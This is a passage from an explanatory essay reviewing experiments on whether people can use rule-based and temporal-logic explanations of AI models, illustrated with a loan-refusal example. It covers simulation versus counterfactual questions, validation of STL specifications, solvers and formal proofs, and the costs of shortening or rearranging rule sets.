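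Lage and colleagues suggest that participants first worked out the answer from the rules and then compared it with the recommendation, so confirming an answer would not save them the work of producing one. A counterfactual question would require them to go through the rules again with the changed detail.

People also gave more wrong answers to counterfactual questions than to simulation questions. Their odds of answering correctly were between 18% and 69% of the odds for simulation, and the drop was significant in five of the six experiments. If people got nine out of ten simulations right, those ratios would put their accuracy on counterfactual questions between about 62% and 86%. The real difference in difficulty is probably larger, because a counterfactual question had only two possible answers and a guess would be right half the time.

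Our applicant's question is whether an income of 31,000 would have changed the refusal. The experiment had no questions of this kind, because every change it asked about moved the alien to a different line of the rules. For our applicant, R2 applies both before and after the change, and the difficulty is noticing that R2 makes R1 irrelevant. The experiment therefore gives only a rough idea of how often applicants would get such questions wrong. Still, an applicant is more likely to want to know what would have changed the decision than whether the refusal follows from the rules, and participants found counterfactual questions hardest.

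### Did longer rules cause mistakes?

The two studies had different results for accuracy. In the 2018 study, participants made more mistakes as explanations got longer. After correction, this effect was significant only in the medicine setting, though the recipe setting showed the same trend. Accuracy was higher with more cognitive chunks, but again the effect was significant only in the medicine setting. In the 2019 study, no kind of complexity significantly affected accuracy in either setting.

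The size of the 2018 effect is uncertain because of a problem with the published numbers. Narayanan and colleagues report weights of −0.0116 per line for recipes and −0.0171 for medicine, which they describe as coming from a logistic regression. If so, each weight is a change in the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and the effect for medicine would be very small. Someone who was right 90% of the time with two lines would still be right almost 89% of the time with ten.

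However, the p-values do not fit a logistic regression. The weight and p-value for recipes together imply a standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, of about 0.004 per line. The 88 participants in that experiment gave 12 answers each, or 1,056 in total, and the number of lines (2, 6 or 10) had a variance of about 10.7. Even under ideal conditions, the standard error of a logistic weight could not be smaller than

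$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\times 1056\times 10.7}} \approx 0.019$$

The implied figure is almost five times too small. It would be an ordinary value for a linear regression, where the weights are changes in the proportion of correct answers. The corresponding weights from 2019 pass the same test, so they do look like weights from a logistic regression.

If the 2018 weights are proportions, each extra line lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for recipes and 1.7 for medicine. Eight more lines would then lower it by about 9 and 14 points, a serious loss on a task where guessing gives 50%. This is an inference, not a reported result. The researchers describe the effects on accuracy as small, which fits better if the weights are logistic coefficients. Until someone reanalyses the data, the safest conclusion from the 2018 results is that longer explanations led to more mistakes, but the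 increase could be trivial or large.

The 2019 results are evidence against a large effect. In both settings, the estimated effect of length was slightly positive, meaning accuracy rose a little with more lines, if it changed at all. The 95% confidence intervals are also fairly narrow. If participants had been right 90% of the time with two lines, the intervals would rule out accuracy below about 85% with ten. So the two studies probably do conflict, and the lack of a significant effect in 2019 is not just the result of a small sample.

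The higher accuracy with more chunks did not recur in 2019 either. Narayanan and colleagues had tentatively linked it to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea that a harder task can push people into slower, more careful thinking. That explanation was reasonable at the time because chunks were among the additions that slowed people down most. In 2019, chunks slowed people by a similar amount, but the estimated effect on accuracy was slightly negative and far from significant.

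Both teams think their instructions hid the effects on accuracy. Participants who put accuracy first could take as long as they needed, so a harder explanation made them slower instead of less accurate. Lage and colleagues expect that under a time limit the delays would turn into mistakes, which is plausible and would matter to an adviser who has ten minutes per client. In pilot studies, time pressure lowered accuracy a lot, because people guessed as time ran out rather than leave a question unanswered. But the prediction requires accuracy to fall further for complex explanations than for simple ones, and the researchers do not report whether it did.

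### Who could do the task at all

The accuracy results cover people who had already shown they could read the rules. Both teams gave participants a tutorial and three practice questions, and offered a second set to those who made a mistake. They then excluded anyone who did not answer every question in at least one set correctly, along with a handful of people who took too long on a single question. This removed 148 of the 600 people recruited in 2018 (25%) and 533 of the 900 recruited in 2019 (59%).

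The teams had good reason to do this, because many of those people were rushing through the task to get paid. But Lage and colleagues also think the tasks were hard for laypeople, since they had designed them for expert users. The practice questions in 2019 included simulation and counterfactual questions as well as a consistency check, which may be why so many more people failed. The results don't show how many of the 533 were careless and how many were confused. A lender who sends R1 to R3 to every refused applicant has no practice round to filter them, so they would probably make more mistakes than the participants in these experiments. Most of those participants were also under 50 and from the United States or Canada, and more than half had a bachelor's degree.

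The response times have a similar limitation, because the researchers calculated them only from correct answers. The estimate of how much time each line adds therefore excludes anyone who struggled with ten lines for two minutes and got the answer wrong, as well as anyone who gave up after ten seconds and guessed wrong. Excluding the slow wrong answers would make long explanations seem quicker to check than they are, and excluding the fast ones would make them seem slower. The net effect is unknown.

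The researchers also wrote all the rules by hand so they could control each kind of complexity separately. In rules that software learns from data, length, repetition and conflicts tend to grow together, and some conditions may be redundant. The display was also more helpful than many real ones. It showed inputs in blue and outputs in orange, and it used the layout that people did best with in pilot studies. A lender that printed its rules as a paragraph in a refusal letter might see larger effects.

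Using aliens removed the influence of prior knowledge, which makes the comparison between explanations cleaner but the task less like an adviser's work. An adviser knows what a debt ratio is and roughly where lenders set the limit. That knowledge could make the rules quicker to read, or lead the adviser to assume what a rule contains without reading it.

### Ratings of longer explanations

Participants disliked longer explanations. In 2018, eight more lines lowered their ratings by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the ten-point scale. In 2019, the same addition raised difficulty ratings by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. In the same experiments, participants rated counterfactual questions a full point harder than simulation questions. The ratings mostly followed the response times, and Lage and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes collect ratings instead of timing people. They caution,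 however, that Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so workers may simply dislike whatever slows them down.

In a sentence quoted by Fürnkranz (2017) in *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, a 2011 survey by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson reports that understandability sometimes had a negative correlation with a model's size or complexity. Read literally, this means that people sometimes found larger models harder to understand. Yet Narayanan and colleagues and Lage and colleagues both cite the survey as evidence that larger models can sometimes be easier to understand, and Fürnkranz also presents it as evidence against common assumptions.

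Either that sentence is worded misleadingly or the later citations have the result backwards. The survey is weak evidence either way, because Allahyari and Lavesson asked people how understandable various models seemed but did not test whether they could use them, and the correlation was clear enough to report for only one of the two datasets. Someone might well prefer a longer model because it seems more thorough and still make more mistakes when checking an output against it.

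### A price formula with two inputs or eight

Better evidence on model size comes from experiments with a different kind of model, a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed amount and adds up the results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate New York apartment prices with the help of one. Each bathroom, for example, added $350,000 to the price.

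Some participants had a model with two features (bathrooms and square footage) and others had one with eight. Within each group, half saw the formula and half saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models almost always gave the same rounded price, so any difference in behavior had to come from how they presented the model.

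In the first experiment, 1,250 people began by guessing what price the model would predict. This is simulation, as in the 2019 alien study, except that the answer is a price instead of a category. People who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. Those who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest, and did worse than people who saw no formula. The comparison that singled out the eight-feature formula was unplanned, but the same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

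Here complexity led to more errors, whereas in the 2019 study it made people slower. The tasks differ enough to account for this. A reader of R2 only has to compare 45% with 40%, but simulating the eight-feature formula exactly takes eight multiplications and a sum, and many people probably estimated instead. A price can also be slightly wrong, while a consistency check is either right or wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also screened their participants much more lightly, asking only how many features the model used. The result therefore doesn't show that eight rules would cause more errors than two, but it does suggest that readers may stop working through an explanation they find too laborious, and that the extra length would then make them less accurate.

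Being able to simulate the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments, participants who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than those who used the eight-feature model without seeing its formula. Participants would have done better by following the model more closely, because its estimates were more accurate on average than theirs.

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly, which makes the task a check of whether the model's price is right. The most extreme was an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued it far too highly because it added value for each bathroom regardless of how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the formula, including how much each bathroom added, stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The same thing happened in the second experiment.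 For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups stayed about equally close to the model's price, perhaps because that layout is less strange.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the apartment's odd layout because the formula gave them so much to read. Two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and those who later saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared.

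Loan rules could distract an adviser in the same way. An adviser busy checking that a debt ratio of 45% triggers R2 may not notice that the figure includes a loan the applicant has already repaid. The apartment experiments suggest two simple precautions. The adviser could look over the application before reading the rules, and the lender could flag anything unusual in it.

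## What happened when people checked everything the rules allowed

An adviser can check our applicant's refusal by going through the rules once with her details. The adviser might also want to know whether the rules treat everyone acceptably. Suppose the lender claims that it always approves people with a stable job and no missed payments. This is false, because R2 refuses such people if their debt ratio is over 40%. An adviser who tests the claim with a debt ratio of 30% will get an approval, and will only discover the error by thinking to try a ratio over 40%.

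Validating a rule set means checking that everything the rules permit is acceptable. A single bad case shows that the rules fail, but to show that they pass, the reader must check every possibility or have an argument that covers them all. The lender's rules give one output per applicant, whereas rules for a robot often only limit what it may do. The robot can then take many paths from the same starting point, and the reader has to imagine them and look for a bad one.

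### A rule about time, in symbols and in words

Engineers often write such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities may change over time. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, give the example of a projector blind that must stay closed for the next five minutes. Two formulas look like candidates:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,300]}\ \text{closed} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{G}_{[0,300]}\ \text{closed}$$

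The first formula means that the blind is closed at some moment in the next 300 seconds, while the second means that it is closed the whole time, as required. F stands for "finally" (or "eventually") and G for "globally" (or "always"). A blind that closes for one second and then opens again satisfies only the first formula.

Understanding a formula is only the start of validating it. For example, the invented rule $\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\ \text{at flag}$ requires a robot on a grid to reach a flag within the next 30 steps. If the robot can stay put or move in any of four directions at each step, it has up to $5^{30}$ possible sequences of moves, or nearly a billion trillion. The rule permits every sequence that reaches the flag, including any that run into a guard on the way.

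### Capture the flag

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people could do this kind of validation. They first reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable to humans, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

Their own experiment had 62 participants. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also recruited specialists in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and verify systems. Each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a pool of 60. A case consisted of a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification, meaning a set of STL constraints on how the blue team could move. Blue won by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red agents, which never moved. There were three possible answers:

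- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols, with operators nested 2 to 4 layers deep.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking one of the three answers at random would have given 33%. Answering "valid" every time would have beaten the average participant, scoring about 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

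Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but they did no better with it, so unfamiliar symbols probably don't explain most of the errors.

Accuracy did depend on whether the specification was valid. People usually judged valid specifications correctly and usually misjudged those that allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. The overall accuracy of 45% combines these two results. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. The adviser who tried only the 30% debt ratio made the same mistake. In a safety check, wrongly accepting a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it lets a dangerous specification through.

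Participants who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was modest (0.28) and scores varied a lot among experienced participants. The 13 who rated their familiarity at 4 or 5 out of 5 were very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so a supervisor could not have used their confidence to decide which judgments to recheck. Siu and colleagues point out that these specialists rarely validate specifications by hand, so their training may not have prepared them for it.

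### Asking people to show their work

If people accept a specification after finding one good plan, making them explore further might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STL*, a follow-up from the same laboratory. In its simpler game, the blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Participants only had to say whether the specification guaranteed a win, so guessing would be right half the time. Each judged ten specifications, which were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols and a depth of 3 to 5.

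A control group only had to say whether a specification was valid. The other two groups first had to draw paths on the map that satisfied the specification. They needed three winning paths to call it valid, or one losing path to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% (13) | 20 minutes |
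| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% (16) | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% (16) | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups beat chance, but they did not differ significantly, even though drawing paths roughly doubled the time taken. The groups were small, with 13 people in the control group and 15 in each of the others after the researchers excluded eight who had given up. The 95% confidence interval for the benefit of drawing paths with feedback is therefore wide, from about −6 to +16 points. This rules out a dramatic improvement, but the benefit could still be large enough to be useful.

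The rise from 45% to 65% between the two studies isn't evidence of progress either, since choosing between two answers instead of three raises the expected score from guessing by 17 points.

In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths people drew broke the specification. But their paths were more likely to be legal when they wrongly accepted a faulty specification than when they correctly rejected one. Those who wrongly accepted one understood the rules well enough to draw winning paths that the rules allowed, but missed the losing path that the rules also allowed. Some people correctly rejected a specification because of a losing path that the rules actually forbade.

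One participant described a better strategy: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." This person looked first for a way to lose by being caught, then for a way to lose by running out of time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search for edge cases like this and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants would be better at it than logicians, but neither study tested that.

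The acceptance bias did not recur in the second study, where accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. The bias may depend on the three-answer format, or the second study may have been too small to detect it. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed another team's data. People had more trouble recognizing that a sequence of events violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

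### Misreading "always", "eventually" and "until"

Those data came from Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), who studied how people misread linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL that counts steps instead of measuring time. Their main surveys covered 68 students from a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before. The formulas were much shorter than the specifications in the capture-the-flag games, and most were about when a red, green or blue light was on. Several misreadings kept coming back:

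- "Red until Green" requires green to come on eventually. Many people thought that red staying on forever would also satisfy it. This was the most common error when students judged whether a sequence satisfied a formula.
- Some people thought that "Red until Green" requires red to go off when green comes on. It doesn't, and both lights can be on together.
- "If red is on, it is on three steps later" applies only to the first step unless the formula begins with "always". People often supplied the missing "always" when reading and left out a necessary one when writing.
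- "Eventually, red is on and is never on again afterwards" seems to mean that red comes on exactly once. But red could flash several times first, because the formula only requires a last time. Four of the researchers made this mistake.

Errors like the last two could cause trouble in validation, because the reader believes the formula excludes behavior that it allows. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Hurley and colleagues left "until" out of their specifications and their participants still got a third of the answers wrong.

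People also did much better when they had only one sequence to consider. In Greenman and colleagues' study, participants judged whether a given sequence satisfied a formula, and 82 of 728 answers (11%) showed one of the misreadings the team catalogued. This task is a consistency check, and these participants had training. But *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic also did well at interpreting and composing temporal-logic queries about an agent's behavior, although some ignored the constraints in a query. Many people therefore seem able to read a temporal formula, but working out everything it allows is much harder.

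### Why longer specifications were not harder

In the alien experiments, extra lines and concepts made people slower. Neither the number of symbols nor the depth of nesting significantly affected accuracy in either capture-the-flag study. There are at least three possible explanations.

Accuracy may have been too low for specification length to reduce it much. People who are close to guessing, or who accept whatever they see, can't do much worse on a longer specification. Siu and colleagues suspect something like this, because their data showed a slight, non-significant trend towards more errors on more complex specifications.

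The range of complexity may also have been too narrow. Siu and colleagues describe their specifications as simple compared with what all but the most basic mobile robots would need. But Hurley and colleagues tested specifications up to twice as long and still found no effect. Neither study included a specification as short as the one about the blind, so they can't show whether people would do well on very short ones.

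The evidence best fits the explanation that most of the difficulty lies in searching the permitted paths, which the length of a specification does not measure. Adding a constraint makes the text longer but can only reduce the number of permitted paths. If the invented rule about reaching the flag is followed by a second rule that the robot must always stay at least two spaces from any guard, the specification becomes more than twice as long but easier to validate, because the reader can see at once that no permitted path runs into a guard. Other additions, such as an exception that applies only between steps 12 and 15, would make both the reading and the search harder, but a symbol count does not distinguish them from additions that help.

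Complexity may still make specifications harder to check. Neither paper reports whether people took longer to check complex ones. Seven of Hurley and colleagues' participants complained about the presentation or syntax of the specifications, and four of them singled out the nesting.

### Leaving the search to software

An obvious reply is that people should not be doing this search at all. Let $\varphi$ be the specification and $\psi$ a formula for winning the game. A program called a solver can look for a path that satisfies

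$$\varphi \wedge \neg\psi$$

which is a path that obeys the rules and loses. If the solver finds one, the user has a counterexample to look at. If it proves that there are none, every permitted path wins. The software also has to check that at least one path satisfies $\varphi$. If the rules say to reach the flag within 10 steps and it is 12 steps away, the search for a losing path will come up empty only because no path obeys the rules. Tools for this exist for STL. The one in POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* can guarantee that a system meets an STL property up to bounds that the user sets.

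When a problem is too large for a solver, a proof can cover every case instead. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small, trustworthy program called a proof checker will reject any invalid step. AI systems now produce such proofs on a scale that nobody could review by hand. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude also turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 129 pages long, into 13 million lines of computer-checked code in 11 days. A mathematician who trusts the checker can skip those lines and confirm only that the theorem and its definitions are stated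 correctly.

This reply seems right about the task that Siu and colleagues set, because software should search for bad outcomes when someone can define a good one. But the researchers chose a game because winning is easy to define. Hurley and colleagues used the game to stand in for aims that are harder to define, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists".

The software can't check whether $\psi$ expresses what people wanted. An engineer who writes F instead of G for the projector blind, and builds a controller to match, will get a valid proof, but the blind may be open for most of the lecture. Greenman and colleagues also point out that no counterexample will appear if the system and the formula are wrong in the same way.

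A proof also holds only under the conditions it assumes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the library proofs apply to particular entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes and a model of one kind of computer. Within those limits, they rule out crashes and memory errors, but a library could still return a wrong answer. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but complains that people mean very different things by "formally verified". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifying and modeling the system becomes the bottleneck. They write for a company that sells verification, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

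### Checking that the specification says what was wanted

Writing the specification also produced the most mistakes in Greenman and colleagues' surveys. Students got 47% of translations from English into LTL wrong, and researchers got 28% wrong. From LTL into English, students got 23% to 24% wrong and researchers 15%. Language models can now do much of the writing, but *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without training in formal methods will struggle to judge whether the resulting formula means what they intended.

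Ye and Yin address this by translating each formula back into plain language and asking the user to accept or correct it. In the blind example, the first attempt was translated as "closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", so the user could see the error without reading any logic. Experts audited 634 specifications that the system had accepted and judged 629 to be correct. However, the main experiments used an automated judge in place of the user. In 280 sessions with real users, people accepted a specification 72% of the time, but the published results don't show how often they were right to. This gap is important because participants in Siu and colleagues' study readily accepted faulty specifications, including ones in plain English. Ye and Yin's users have an easier task, though, because they compare a sentence with their own intention and don't have to work out its consequences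 on a map.

Another approach is to show people examples of what a formula allows. *STL Debugger*, a tool from *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), does this for engineers writing rules about dangerous traffic situations. Its developers found it useful even though they have backgrounds in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) goes further and has software choose the examples. For a delivery robot, the user might accept a run with a pickup followed by a delivery and reject one where both happen at once. The software then finds a run that its current formula and an alternative classify differently, such as two pickups followed by one delivery, and asks the user about it.

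The user judges one run at a time and never has to search for a bad one. The method can expose a misunderstanding only if the software considers a formula that captures the difference. For the lender's claim, the software could pick out an applicant with a stable job, no missed payments and a debt ratio of 45% and ask the adviser whether the lender should refuse her.

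## Shortening and arranging the rules, and what it costs

Most people who receive a rule-based explanation have no solver to search it for them. The supplier can help by giving them fewer or shorter rules, or by laying out the same rules so that they are quicker to read. Changing the layout doesn't affect fidelity, but cutting usually reduces it, and some of the damage doesn't show up in the fidelity figure.

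### What a cut does to the loan explanation

Suppose the lender's computer runs exactly R1 to R3, so the full set has 100% fidelity. The lender refused 120 of its last 1,000 applicants. Only R1 applied to 20 of them, only R2 applied to 60, and both applied to the other 40, including our applicant. The lender wants to send her a shorter explanation. Every version includes the default of approving anyone whom no rule refuses.

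| Rules shown | Predicates | Fidelity | What our applicant would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R2 and R3 | 5, plus 2 in the definition | 100% | Her debt ratio must fall, and her income or payment record must also improve |
| R1 and R2 | 3 | 100% | The same |
| R2 only | 1 | 98% | A lower debt ratio would be enough (false) |
| R1 only | 2 | 94% | A higher income would be enough (false) |
| None | 0 | 88% | The lender should have approved her (false) |

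Dropping R3 changes no decisions. Dropping R2 as well turns 60 refusals into approvals, so R1 alone reproduces only half of the refusals. Fidelity is still 94%, largely because this lender approves most people. An explanation with no rules would reach 88%.

R1 refuses our applicant, as the lender did, so her case counts towards the 94% that match. But she would wrongly conclude from R1 that an income of 30,000 would get her approved, when R2 would still refuse her. Fidelity compares outputs for applicants as they are, whereas she wants to know what would happen if her income were higher. A supplier could test for this kind of error by changing one input at a time in each past application and checking whether the short version still matches the model.

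### Software that trades fidelity against length

Algorithms can make such cuts in models with far more rules. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced one that learns interpretable decision sets. It scores each set on the precision and recall of its rules, and on how few and short they are and how little they overlap. Filip and Kliegr explain in *PyIDS* that the user sets weights to balance these aims. The algorithm learns from real outcomes, so the rules are themselves the model. On data about diagnoses, school dropouts and bail, its sets had up to 62% fewer rules than decision lists from leading methods, and were nearly as accurate as random forests, which combine many decision trees.

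Its successor, MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), learns from a black box's outputs instead. Lakkaraju and colleagues define its task as choosing the two-level decision set $R$ that solves

$$\max_{R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{5}\lambda_i f_i(R) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{size}(R)\le\epsilon_1,\ \ \text{maxwidth}(R)\le\epsilon_2,\ \ \text{numdsets}(R)\le\epsilon_3$$

The user chooses the three limits, which cap the number of rules, the longest condition and the number of outer conditions. Each $f_i$ is a score, and its weight $\lambda_i$ determines how much length, overlap or error the algorithm will accept in exchange for something else:

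| Weight | What it buys |
|---|---|
| $\lambda_1$ | Fewer predicates in total |
| $\lambda_2$ | Outer and inner conditions that use different features |
| $\lambda_3$ | Fewer cases that match more than one rule |
| $\lambda_4$ | More cases that match at least one rule (cover) |
| $\lambda_5$ | Fewer cases where a rule fires with the wrong output |

The fidelity weight, $\lambda_5$, buys less than one might expect. Suppose that 20 of the 60 people whom R2 alone refused also match R3. Dropping R2 removes one predicate. It also removes 60 overlaps (40 with R1 and 20 with R3), which the formula counts twice, and leaves 40 people with no rule. The score therefore changes by

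$$\lambda_1 + 120\,\lambda_3 - 40\,\lambda_4$$

With equal weights, the set without R2 scores higher, and raising $\lambda_5$ makes no difference. This is because the formula counts errors only when a rule fires, so removing R2 adds no errors to the count. The 40 people without a rule fall to the default, whose errors the formula ignores. The other 20 now get R3's approval, which the formula already counted as an error when R2 overrode it. The 2019 paper's text describes this term as the number of cases the explanation gets wrong, which would include all 60, but its formula doesn't match that description. A supplier who uses the formula should therefore measure the fidelity of the finished explanation separately, as the researchers did in their experiments.

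Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so MUSE uses a local search that is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because the researchers keep the scores positive by subtracting each penalty from a large constant, and with equal weights an explanation with no rules would get almost the maximum score. The method therefore has to be judged on its results.

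MUSE can choose only from a list of candidate conditions, usually produced by a program that finds combinations that occur often in the data. An exception for a rare group may therefore never make the list, whatever the weights. A supplier can also remove features from the list. Lakkaraju and Bastani did this to produce explanations that left out the model's use of race and gender but still had at least 97% fidelity.

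The same control can help the reader. Lakkaraju and Caruana tested an earlier version of MUSE on 33 people, who answered questions about a model that diagnoses depression. One question was whether they could be sure that the model would label a 65-year-old woman healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true of her. People got 94.5% of answers right with the two-level sets and took an average of 160 seconds per question, compared with 89.2% and 231 seconds with interpretable decision sets, and 83.7% and 369 seconds with decision lists. Another 11 people, who saw two-level sets organized around the features in each question, got 98.3% right and took 78 seconds.

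The accuracy figures are not very reliable. If the 33 people were split evenly, each group gave 55 answers, and the gap between the first two groups is about three answers. The explanations also differed in content, not just structure. Still, fitting the explanation to the question saved enough time to take seriously, and the lender could do something similar by putting the rules that mention income first when an applicant asks about income.

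### One rule for one decision

A more drastic cut is to show only a rule that covers the case at hand. An anchor is a local rule of this kind. It is a condition $A$ that is true of the case $x$ and that nearly always comes with the same output from the model $f$. Two numbers describe it:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\bigl(f(z)=f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr) \qquad\qquad \text{coverage}(A) = P\bigl(z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr)$$

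Here $z$ is a case drawn from some chosen population. Precision is how often the rule is right where it applies, and coverage is how often it applies. Suppose that 75 of the lender's 1,000 applicants had two or more missed payments, and that the lender refused 72 of them. Our applicant then has at least three possible anchors:

| Anchor for "refuse" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio over 40% | 100% | 10% |
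| Two or more missed payments and income under 30,000 | 100% | 6% |
| Two or more missed payments | 96% | 7.5% |

The usual method sets a minimum precision, such as 95%, and looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that pass. Here it would choose the debt ratio. The third anchor would also pass, even though missed payments alone are not enough for a refusal. It is one condition shorter than R1 but is wrong about three people with higher incomes. A sufficient reason must meet a stricter standard, holding for every possible case and containing no unnecessary conditions. Software usually estimates an anchor's precision from a sample, so even a measured 100% does not guarantee that the anchor is sufficient.

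Adding a condition can raise precision but can never raise coverage, so someone with an unusual application may get a long rule that applies to hardly anyone else. Even a perfectly precise anchor shows what was enough for the output, not what would change it. The first anchor would therefore mislead our applicant just as R2 alone would. Printing both of her sufficient reasons takes three predicates instead of one and avoids the mistake.

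### Leaving out steps of the reasoning

Some systems can record how they reached a conclusion, but the record is often far too long to read. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) worked with a logic-based system that detects events such as illegal fishing and records every inference in a proof trace. They shortened the traces in three steps, first removing routine logic, such as joining two facts with "and", then the rules that link facts to a conclusion, and finally background knowledge.

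For our applicant, the first step would delete the line that combines her missed payments and her low income into one statement. The second would delete the text of R1 and R2, leaving her figures and the word "refuse". The third would delete general facts, such as "45 is more than 40".

The team recruited 123 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 111. Each person saw six pairs of explanations about weather or maritime events, a shorter and a longer one in each pair, and rated how satisfying, complete and trustworthy each explanation was. People generally rated the longer one higher. But the full trace did no better than the version without routine logic, and 65% of the people who compared those two thought the full trace added nothing helpful.

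People's opinions of background knowledge depended on its content. They did not need to read that 35 degrees is more than 25 in an explanation of a heatwave, but some valued the humidity levels in an explanation of thunderstorm asthma. They mostly wanted to keep the linking rules, which the researchers had put in footnotes. Five experts with defence backgrounds gave similar answers. One needed the rule for illegal fishing because the technical definition does not require catching a fish.

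Participants in this study didn't have to check anything, so their ratings aren't evidence of which version would have helped them do so. The significance threshold was also a lenient 10%. There is a stronger reason to keep the linking rules, R1 and R2. When the second step removes them, an adviser who sees "two missed payments, income 28,000, debt ratio 45%: refuse" cannot tell whether the refusal follows from the lender's policy. The first step removes only text, so it doesn't prevent this consistency check.

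### The same rules in a different layout

A table with one column for each input keeps every rule and every condition:

| | Missed payments | Income | Debt ratio | Stable job | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 or more | Under 30,000 | | | Refuse |
| R2 | | | Over 40% | | Refuse |
| R3 | None | | | Yes | Approve |

A reader can look down a single column to see which rules use missed payments. Conflicts are also easier to find. R1 and R3 have incompatible entries under missed payments, so they can never both fire. R2 and R3 have no column in common, so an applicant can match both.

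Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, measured how much time such a layout saves. They recruited 338 people online and analysed results from 303, who worked with 18 rules about eight features. The rules came from diabetes data, but the researchers renamed the features after minerals because people in a pilot study had answered from general knowledge. One group read the rules as ordinary text, and the other three saw them in aligned columns containing text, small graphics or both.

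In the first task, people found the rules that matched a partly described patient and worked out their most common prediction. This took just over 40 seconds with ordinary text and 18 to 19 seconds less with any of the aligned layouts. In the second task, people found the most common value of one mineral in the rules that predicted high risk. Aligned text saved about 7 seconds and aligned graphics about 11. In both tasks, accuracy with the aligned layouts stayed within three percentage points of accuracy with ordinary text.

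Estimates from the alien experiments suggest that an 18-second saving equals the time readers need for between 5 and 18 extra lines. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Readers saved the 18 seconds while scanning and counting across many rules, which is where columns help most, and they never had to resolve a conflict. An adviser checking one refusal against three rules would save much less.

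Earlier comparisons found different formats to be best. A review by Yuan and colleagues describes a 2011 experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people did better with decision tables than with trees or lists of rules. But Subramanian and colleagues found trees better than tables for simulating investment decisions, and in another study structured if-then-else text worked better than both when people had to find the conditions for a given action. The best format probably depends on the question the reader has to answer.

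Turning a list into a set changes what each rule means. Lakkaraju and colleagues asked people multiple-choice questions about both kinds of model, and people given decision sets were 17% more accurate and 22% faster than those given decision lists. The difference was greater when people had to describe in writing which cases belonged to a class. With sets, they were three times as accurate and used 74% fewer words. Most people described both kinds of model as a collection of separate conditions, which is right for a set but ignores the "else" in a list.

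This is good evidence that readers overlook the order of a list, but weaker evidence for how much sets help, because the algorithm that produced the sets also produces fewer and shorter rules. Sets can also mislead readers when rules conflict, as R2 and R3 do.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four things cannot all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Their main inequality is

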